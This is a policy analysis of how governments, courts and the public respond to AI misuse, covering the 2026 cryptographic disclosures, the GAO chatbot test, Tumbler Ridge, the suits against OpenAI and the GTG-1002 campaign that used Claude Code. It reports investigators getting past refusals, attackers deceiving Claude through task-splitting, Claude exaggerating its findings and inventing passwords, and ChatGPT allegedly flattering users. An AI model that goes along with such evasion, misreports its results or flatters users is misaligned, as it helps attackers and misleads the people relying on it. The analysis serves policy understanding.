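In the first week of December 2026, AI developers and government agencies cooperated publicly over discoveries whose details they kept secret. On December 2 the NSA urged the owners and vendors of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA and two other government offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the switch the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

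Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption while testing unreleased models. Both had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and began adding safeguards to stop any of their models from helping people develop such attacks.

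Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described how researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened a digital signature scheme called HAWK and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publication endangered nobody. The December findings concern encryption that people depend on now, which explains the secrecy better than any general habit of the company or the agencies.

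The government responded warmly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements, and that the White House circulated the companies' text alongside one from Clayton, the intelligence director. Clayton, who both needs the companies and supervises them, called cooperation between them and the government essential to national security and said it was critical that they act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the Accord.

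This is good evidence that officials will work closely with developers that bring them something important. It is weaker evidence about misuse attacks, because there was no attack and the companies were reporting a problem they had discovered but that had always existed. The visible information also went mainly from the companies to the government, and outsiders don't know whether the NSA told the companies anything secret in return. The government did not depend on either company, because the two rivals made the discoveries separately and one would still have warned it if the other had kept quiet.

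Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a critique published the day before the joint statement, describes how the secrecy harmed everyone else. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, had not named any affected algorithms. Outside experts were inferring which ones were affected from the methods the NSA wanted removed, and the people who knew were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. Soghoian warns that frightened organizations may rush the change and break important systems. He also asks whether the NSA, which calls itself the largest American employer of mathematicians, had already known about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

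Secrecy has a more practical limit in the hospital story, because the fix, the signs of infection and the list of hostile addresses have to reach thousands of hospitals, and hardly anyone who runs a hospital network has a security clearance. Officials could reasonably classify how they know which foreign service is responsible, but classifying the countermeasure would keep it from the hospitals that need it. A developer could therefore work hard on the response for a month without needing to learn anything classified.

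### How a threat becomes a secret

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of why governments sometimes choose secrecy anyway. It describes a process called securitization, which starts when someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the state or its population, faces a threat to its survival. Securitization succeeds only if the audience that matters accepts this claim, and leaders can then set aside rules that would normally bind them. Because the theory concerns how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, it can be applied whether or not the danger is real.

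After the hospital attack, prosecutors would normally bring charges in open court, legislators would hold public hearings, and an agency that needed software would invite bids. But if the president says that a foreign power has attacked the nation's ability to keep its people alive, and Congress and the public agree, agencies can classify the logs, brief a few members of Congress in private and award a contract without competition by citing urgency. Few people would object in the first week. The contract and the classification may still be in place a year later, because officials would have to decide to end them and would feel little pressure to do so.

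The theory does not predict who gets the blame. Officials could describe the developer as a national asset under attack, an ally in the defense or part of the danger. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde use the term "functional actor" for someone who strongly affects a security issue but is neither under threat nor raising the alarm, and their example is a polluting company. A developer with poor safeguards would fit that description fairly well. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 show that the US government can use national-security powers against a developer as readily as on its behalf. An agency can also punish a company in secret by dropping it from briefings.

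The December disclosure only partly fits securitization theory. Officials got secrecy while playing the danger down, and one told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food. Officials hardly needed emergency powers, since the companies were willing to keep quiet and security researchers ordinarily withhold the details of a flaw until it is fixed. The theory probably explains more about a crisis in which someone resists secrecy, such as a developer that wants to publish or a court that wants the logs.

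### Proposals for a standing partnership

Some advocates of closer ties want to establish them before an emergency. Zelikow and colleagues, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, propose a permanent "coalition security enterprise", with the United States and Britain at its core. Governments would work out what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced models. Companies would do most of the technical work, which might include training models to cause harm so they can learn how to counter them. An intermediary body would protect each company's trade secrets and stay separate from the regulators.

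In return, the companies could get long-term contracts, faster permits for data centers, help defending those centers, and some protection from liability if they followed official guidance. The president could use the Defense Production Act to force them to take part, but the essay advises against relying heavily on coercion or nationalization. If official testing found catastrophic risks that far outweighed a product's usefulness, Zelikow and colleagues write, the resulting liability might bankrupt even the biggest companies.

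The essay allowed for civilian institutes to take the lead and called for keeping the partnership's evaluators separate from regulators, which was meant to make companies comfortable with closer ties. Those ties have since formed, as the essay favored, but with less of that separation. The NSA leads the testing of hacking abilities, and Emil Michael, who is building the channel for jailbreak reports, also threatens export controls.

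Generous and colleagues make a narrower recommendation. They want defense agencies to be able to use the best models, and they see too little computing infrastructure and slow procurement as the main obstacles. They also note that China already ties its AI companies closely to its military. Their paper is partly a plan for a larger role for the national laboratories, so their employer has an interest in it. In November 2025 they argued that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods of factoring, the problem behind some common encryption, for a few hundred dollars, and that a country that didn't try this itself could not know what others might find. Their technical judgment looks good a year later, since the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 are the kind of surprise they had in mind.

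Belfield (2024) proposes the most ambitious plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States and its allies would train frontier models jointly with companies at heavily guarded sites. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan rests on the forecast that, if training costs keep rising as they have, only the richest companies and states will be able to pay for the largest models.

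These papers all recommend partnership, but they mostly predict that models will become more dangerous, training will become more expensive and governments will fall further behind the companies. None of them predicts that a misuse attack would bring the partnership about, and a government can need something badly for years without acquiring it. One reason, which Generous and colleagues mention, is a long-standing reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive. An attack on hospitals would remove that reluctance immediately, but it would not speed up procurement, so in the first weeks agencies would mostly have to use the suppliers they already had.

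## Why might the same attack cost developers their standing?

Lawyers for the families in the hospital story would argue that the developer was negligent because it knew criminals would try to use its model and still told the public that its safeguards worked. They would add that the developer could have refused the group's requests or reported the accounts, and that it made money by selling access. Senators and journalists would make much the same argument without having to prove it in court.

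American judges generally ask whether a company owed the victims a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the harm. A company usually has no duty to control strangers, and a stranger's crime can relieve it of liability even if it was careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the common law that judges often follow, makes an exception when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the master key in the lobby can still be partly liable if a burglar uses it.

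### The GAO test

By the end of 2026, no large developer could plausibly claim that violent misuse had surprised it. In April, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, posed as attackers and questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested each chatbot once, on a randomly assigned scenario of either a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

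All four platforms produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18. The requests set off safeguards on every platform, such as refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

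GAO did not test every step of the plans and found some errors in them. Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology audits, said the tests were not a statistically significant sample (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). OpenAI and Google replied that GAO had used older models, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards since. The information was not new, but GAO says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. One run per platform cannot show how long the same person would have needed with a search engine.

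GAO made no recommendations. Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who requested the study, concluded that unless Congress acts, a major attack planned with AI is "a question of when—not if". She plans at least one hearing early in 2027. Her conclusion goes further than the test, which showed that people can obtain such plans but not how many would use them. But a plaintiff needs only to show that the company had fair warning, and a federal report that names its product would be strong evidence of that.

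### Promises about safety

The company's own statements would then be used against it. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission", along with advertising that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Courts often treat a general statement about a company's mission as too vague to mislead anyone, but a claim that a product is safe for a particular group is easier to test.

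Anthropic has been more candid. It told GAO that it does not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system, and in June it said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Such candor makes it harder to accuse a company of deception but also helps a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the misuse.

The patients in the hospital story probably never saw an AI company's advertising, so a misleading claim about safeguards would not have caused their deaths. This part of the argument is more useful to a state attorney general, who in many states can seek penalties for deceptive advertising without finding a customer who relied on it.

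### Could the company have refused?

Developers have a serious reply to the claim that they should have stopped the attackers. The security engineer Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. He considers the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and points out that skilled attackers can switch to open models. He would put more effort into limiting the damage from misuse.

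Negligence law doesn't require perfect safeguards, however. Under a common test from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company should take a precaution if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Since no safeguard reduces P to zero, the useful comparison for an AI developer is between B and (P₀ − P₁) × L, where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with the precaution. Suppose that following up every serious alert would cost $3 million a year and cut the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. That would reduce expected losses by $10 million a year, so a reasonable company would follow up the alerts, even though an attack could still happen.

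Rescorla's point about open models affects the same calculation. If the hospital group would have switched to an open-weight model, P₁ is hardly lower than P₀, and the developer can also argue that its failure did not cause the harm. This defense is good when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. It is weaker when the attacker is a lone, impulsive person who would not have known how to run such a model, and GAO's investigators needed only common techniques.

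Chatbots also differ in how they respond to obvious requests for help with violence. In simulated conversations from late 2025, they gave usable help about 75 percent of the time on average and discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases, while Claude discouraged it in 76 percent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A plaintiff suing one of the worse performers could argue that a competitor had already shown safer behavior was possible. Yet GAO got the help it sought from Claude a few months later, so good behavior in the first exchange does not reliably predict how a chatbot will respond to someone who keeps trying.

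### Tumbler Ridge

The first major dispute over whether a developer should have reported a user arose in Canada. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's account and staff had reviewed it. The reviewers did not see "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for telling the police. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

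According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the victims' families allege that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political contacts, overruled the investigators. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September. No court has tested either account. If the families are right, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that dangerous users are hard to detect, because its staff had detected this one.

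OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so the public doesn't know what ChatGPT said or whether it helped. The shooting may therefore not count as a misuse attack. The province mainly blames OpenAI for keeping quiet, and it could have made that complaint even if the model had refused every request.

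There is a reasonable case against reporting every user who looks dangerous. Suppose 500 of 500 million users are planning violence, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 450 planners and about 500,000 innocent users. Sending all their conversations to the police would be a huge invasion of privacy and would make the real threats hard to find. However, developers use human reviewers to reduce the number of false alarms, and people at OpenAI had already looked at the Tumbler Ridge account.

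Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, quickly summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa (Global News, *OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), and the ministers of justice and public safety also took part in the meeting. Two days later, O'Leary promised direct contacts for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today, because it had loosened its criteria and no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time.

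This concession is awkward for OpenAI. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. She did not mention any attempt to apply the criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Courts normally exclude evidence of improvements made after an injury when it is offered to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover changes made before the injury.

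OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW (2026). The episode also gave Canadian police a direct line to the company. This is much less than a national-security partnership, but it shows that officials can cooperate with a developer in the same week that they blame it.

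The province may still lose. The lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026) that its legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge such threats, and a judge could easily decide that a chatbot company's relationship with a user is too limited to create that duty. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

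### Florida and the eight states

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on June 1, was the first by a state. It relies heavily on the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student who had consulted ChatGPT killed two people. It also mentions Tumbler Ridge and the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion. The state alleges negligence, gross negligence, and deceptive and unfair business practices, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable. State prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation. According to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026), OpenAI has insisted that ChatGPT only gave the gunman factual information and was not responsible.

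Florida's complaint emphasizes profit. It alleges that OpenAI's value rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in less than four years while the company neglected safety, and that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. The design claim matters more, because a design that rewards agreement could make a violent user worse. The revenue from any one attacker is trivial. The hospital group's few dozen accounts might have brought in a few thousand dollars, and a company can be negligent even if it earns nothing. Profit would mostly influence how a jury sees the defendant and whether it awards punitive damages.

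On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. These are mainly consumer-protection cases, modeled on one in which New Mexico won $942 million from Meta in penalties and other relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states therefore need to show that OpenAI misled people about its product, which may be easier than proving that a chatbot caused a killing.

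The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand has little to do with the shootings and suggests that attorneys general will use a lawsuit about past harm to regulate AI more broadly.

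OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In court it will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output and that the people involved were in crisis long before they used it. It may also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep the Islamic State off its service. But that case concerned content written by Twitter's users, not text generated by the company's own product.

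These suits are imperfect evidence about misuse attacks because many of the claims concern people who harmed themselves. In the hospital case, the argument would be about monitoring and account checks rather than an overly friendly chatbot leading the criminals astray. Juries have less experience with those issues, and expert witnesses would matter more.

### How people and officials assign blame

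The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs sorts corporate crises by how responsible the public holds the firm. In *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007), he groups product tampering by outsiders with natural disasters, because the firm is also a victim. Technical failures bring moderate blame, while human error and deliberate misconduct bring the most, because people think the firm could have avoided the harm. A history of similar crises increases the blame.

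The public would at first see the hospital attack as something like product tampering, but could come to see it as an avoidable failure if someone found an alert that nobody had followed up. In Tumbler Ridge this shift took less than two weeks, because the news that OpenAI had banned the account was out by February 21. OpenAI would also start the next crisis with a worse record than a developer the public had never associated with a killing. Coombs advises firms not to combine denial with apology. OpenAI has apologized in Canada and denied responsibility in Florida. That is defensible because the facts differ, but lawyers can still quote the Canadian apology in cases elsewhere.

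In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argues that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The tactics he lists include passing the buck and finding a scapegoat. After the hospital attack, officials would face questions about underfunded hospital security and about warnings that agencies had failed to pass on. They could avoid those questions more easily by blaming a rich company with embarrassing logs.

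The Canadian ministers who summoned OpenAI may have acted partly to protect themselves. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic, argues that the deeper failure was Parliament's, because it had never established what an AI company must do when it detects dangerous behavior. The ministers were at least partly responsible for that gap. But OpenAI's conduct also gave them good reason to be angry, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

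Weaver's theory can also predict the opposite reaction. If the NSA had examined the model before release and raised no objection, the agency's director would share the embarrassment and might prefer to describe the attack as unstoppable. State attorneys general and opposition senators would not have been involved, so they could blame both the developer and the administration.

There is less evidence about the public. No well-known survey experiment seems to ask people to divide blame between a malicious user and an AI developer. In the nearest study, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed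 the machine less. This hints that a killer who used AI would draw blame away from the developer, but none of the drivers in the study meant any harm, and people can hold a murderer fully responsible and still want the company punished.

### OpenAI's federal business

Meanwhile, OpenAI's work for the Pentagon grew. On February 9, the day before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join the military's AI platform, which serves 3 million civilian and military staff. Two weeks after Florida sued, Kelley and Konkel reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026) that the launch was still on course.

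The military's version of ChatGPT arrived on August 31, after a delay. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing before the Pentagon approved the product for unclassified work, which may explain the delay better than doubts about the lawsuits. Grok, which was not part of Florida's suit, arrived the same day, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). There is no public sign that OpenAI lost a federal contract or any access because of the shootings.

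The states accuse OpenAI of refusing too few requests, but the Pentagon wanted even fewer refusals. Records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. This does not contradict the states' case, because soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons and their employer knows who they are. But a reputation for answering too readily may do a developer little harm with the Pentagon.

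So far, the lawsuits have not hurt OpenAI's standing with federal agencies. Microsoft likewise kept its federal business after a government review board called its 2023 breach preventable. The evidence is limited because OpenAI's military work was under way before the lawsuits, none of the victims was a federal agency, and less than a year has passed since Tumbler Ridge. Federal officials can also quickly act against a developer for their own reasons, as happened to Anthropic with the June export-control order.

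Florida's criminal investigation may be a bigger threat to OpenAI's contracts than any of the civil suits. Federal procurement rules let agencies suspend a contractor after an indictment for an offense that indicates a lack of business integrity. Agencies can make exceptions for compelling reasons, which might include dependence on a product. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs one of the largest hospital systems in the country. If the group behind the hospital attack had hit those hospitals, the federal government would be a victim of the attack as well as the developer's customer.

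## What happened after Chinese state hackers used Claude in 2025?

In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. No known case fits the hospital story better, because outsiders deliberately misused a hosted model whose developer had records of what they did. The damage was much smaller, though. The attackers stole data, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

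### Ten days in September

The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, using Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run software with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

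The attackers had told Claude that they were security professionals testing defenses, and they split the job into tasks that each looked harmless. Within two weeks of the first attack Anthropic could confirm, one of its automated monitors flagged the activity and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It also gave technical signs of the attack to partners, including rival developers with which it had agreements to share threat information. Anthropic's report does not name the authorities, give the date it first contacted them or make clear whether the company warned all 30 targets.

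The public learned of the campaign on November 13, about seven weeks after those ten days ended. Anthropic caught the attack only because it happened on a platform with its own threat-intelligence staff, according to *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. That supports one step in the case for partnership, that a developer can hold evidence nobody else has. But Anthropic has not described any agency helping it shut the attackers out of Claude, and it did so within days, which gave officials little time to become dependent on the company.

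### Doubts about the disclosure

Security researchers complained almost immediately that they could not check the story. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which investigators usually release so that others can search for them on their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Another response came from Jen Easterly, who used to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. She gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but said it was still unclear which tasks the AI had really sped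 up. Anthropic also had to correct its public summary the next day, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Anthropic had a commercial motive for disclosing the attack. He told Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who had commented on it, that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun believed Anthropic was frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so his employer had an interest too, and Anthropic did not ask for limits on them in its report. But a month later, Anthropic used the attack to argue for more government testing of models and for limits on chip sales to China, which it already favored.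 The disclosure therefore helped the company politically, but it also required the company to admit that foreign spies had used its product for up to two weeks before anyone there noticed.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. He also conceded that people had done the hardest part, building the system that directed Claude. He estimated that without Claude, the attack would have needed a team of about ten people.

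Private sharing is reasonable for the organizations that received the indicators, but it doesn't help a hospital or small business without a sharing agreement. Anthropic could probably have published more. The Stack points out that the security firm Volexity had released technical indicators in October with a report on a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

Klein's public evidence for blaming China was circumstantial. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, its targets would have interested the Ministry of State Security, and it worked office hours and paused for a Chinese holiday. He said he had more evidence that he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose an American model monitored by its owner, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. That is possible,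 but the group took some trouble to hide where it was connecting from. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

### Two letters

Congress largely accepted Anthropic's account. On November 26, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The three Republican chairmen who signed the letter recognized "the central role Anthropic plays in detecting and disrupting this activity". They also wrote that the campaign showed what state hackers could do with American AI systems "even when providers maintain strong safeguards" and react quickly. The second statement is more useful to Anthropic because it implies that good precautions would not have prevented the attack, which is close to what a lawyer would argue in defending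 the company against a negligence claim.

But the chairmen apparently made no inquiries of their own. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, including the one for the words about its central role, and the twelfth cites a Wall Street Journal article about the same disclosure. Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone in Congress had examined the safeguards before calling them strong. The compliment also came in an invitation, where some politeness is normal. CyberScoop nevertheless described the letter as commending Anthropic for its disclosure. In a statement reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, committee chairman Andrew Garbarino expressed alarm about the "foreign adversary" and did not criticize the company.

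On December 2, Senator Maggie Hassan and a Republican colleague, Joni Ernst, wrote a more searching letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House (Office of Senator Hassan, 2025). They asked when Anthropic had first notified his office or another agency, which agencies had joined the investigation, and whether the hackers had targeted the US government or its contractors. They also asked how agencies were "assisting Anthropic and any impacted entities".

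By asking about assistance, the senators treated Anthropic like the organizations under attack, as a company the government should help. Their question about notification was less comfortable, since telling the government late would have made Anthropic look secretive. That question also suggests that Congress knew little. Eleven weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, a senior member of the Senate Homeland Security Committee and a member of the Armed Services Committee's cyber panel were still asking when it had told the government. They wanted answers by January 9. Cairncross's office did not immediately comment, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

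### The December hearing

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to testify on December 17 instead of Amodei. The other witnesses were a Google vice president, the head of a quantum-security company and a venture capitalist. No agency official testified, so the hearing could show legislators' views of Anthropic but not the agencies' views.

Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the session, thanked the company for its report and called the attack a wake-up call. The official transcript, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), also shows Josh Brecheen, the chairman of the oversight subcommittee, excusing the whole industry by saying that such attackers would find other ways to get the technology even if American companies had safeguards. CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with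 fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* attributes that remark to Graham. The remark is more significant coming from Brecheen, whose job that day was oversight, than it would be from a company defending itself.

Brecheen then asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham could not name one and promised to follow up. He also could not tell Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, what the department and CISA could see when criminals misused AI tools. Graham runs a research team, not the company's government relations, and the FBI or an intelligence agency may have handled the case. Still, a company with close working ties to the department would probably have prepared its witness for Brecheen's question.

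The most direct challenge came from Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, who asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that the attackers had hidden their location, broken the work into innocent-looking parts and deceived the model about its purpose. Magaziner, speaking as a layman, said a request for help in finding vulnerabilities "ought to be flagged". But a filter that blocked such requests would also stop defenders, as Hugging Face found the following summer. A better question would have been how many suspicious requests Anthropic's monitors missed before one set off the investigation.

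Magaziner also asked what regulation would guarantee adequate guardrails. Google's witness, Royal Hansen, pointed to a security framework his company had published. Graham did not answer, and Magaziner's time ran out. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, worried that human investigators had been necessary to catch the attack and that AI might soon leave them no role. He seemed to think at first that the hackers had broken into Anthropic's own systems, and Graham corrected him.

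Democrats were angrier with the Trump administration. Magaziner and Shri Thanedar of Michigan attacked its decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in writing that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year. Graham took a similar position on chip sales, saying that Chinese developers with enough computing power could train models whose attacks would be harder for Americans to detect. He praised the administration's other work on AI, but Anthropic was unlikely to win over the executive branch by opposing it on chip sales.

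Members of both parties described the campaign as an attack on the United States. Ogles said it was meant to undermine the country, and Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack against the United States. Graham's written testimony was vaguer, describing the targets as about 30 systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic has not named them. Withholding the names protects the victims, and it also meant that no victim was there to complain about Claude.

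Nobody at the hearing proposed a penalty or suggested that Anthropic owed the victims anything. Graham asked for faster government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and wider use of AI by defenders. Ogles promised to contact each witness personally and suggested a working group with industry that would report to Congress. LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that no concrete legislative proposals were under consideration.

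### Did the campaign change anything?

The US government did much of what Graham asked for over the next year, but most of it had begun before the attack. Anthropic, for example, already had a testing agreement with CAISI, which Graham (2025) described as unpaid in a disclosure form for the hearing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had finished more than 40 assessments by then. The three companies signed eight months after the GTG-1002 campaign, which had not involved their models. They more likely signed when they did because Anthropic had revealed Mythos Preview the month before.

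Efforts to share information began even earlier. In January 2025, Anthropic and four other companies helped CISA write a guide to reporting AI security threats (Axios, *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, 2025). In March, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange warnings about vulnerabilities and threats (*FMF Information Sharing*). President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing center to connect companies with the government. On September 9, about a week before Anthropic noticed the attack, Cairncross asked for more cooperation with the private sector (The National, 2025).

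Work on the sharing center showed little sign of urgency after the campaign. In February 2026, CISA was still discussing how the center should work (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies were reviewing a draft plan and that there was no launch date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Two weeks after the administration published its new cybersecurity strategy, Cairncross said he wanted companies to "illuminate the battlefield" for the government by telling it what they saw, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anthropic had done roughly that, but Cairncross had held the same general view before the attack.

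Anthropic's dealings with the House committee did become closer. In April 2026 it and OpenAI gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In May Anthropic briefed members on Mythos (Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026)), and CyberScoop noted that Graham was again one of its representatives. The December hearing may have made those meetings easier to arrange. But the meetings were about what the new models could do, and OpenAI got the same access although it was not the developer in the 2025 case. Giving classified briefings to congressional staff also doesn't show that an intelligence agency was sharing secrets with Anthropic.

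Washington seems to have responded more urgently to Mythos, which raised the prospect of attacks with a much stronger model, than to GTG-1002, an actual attack with a moderately capable one. In May, 35 House members asked Cairncross for a joint response plan with industry and wider access for defenders to models like Mythos, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026). The June executive order on testing followed, and Ogles welcomed it at another hearing two days later (House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

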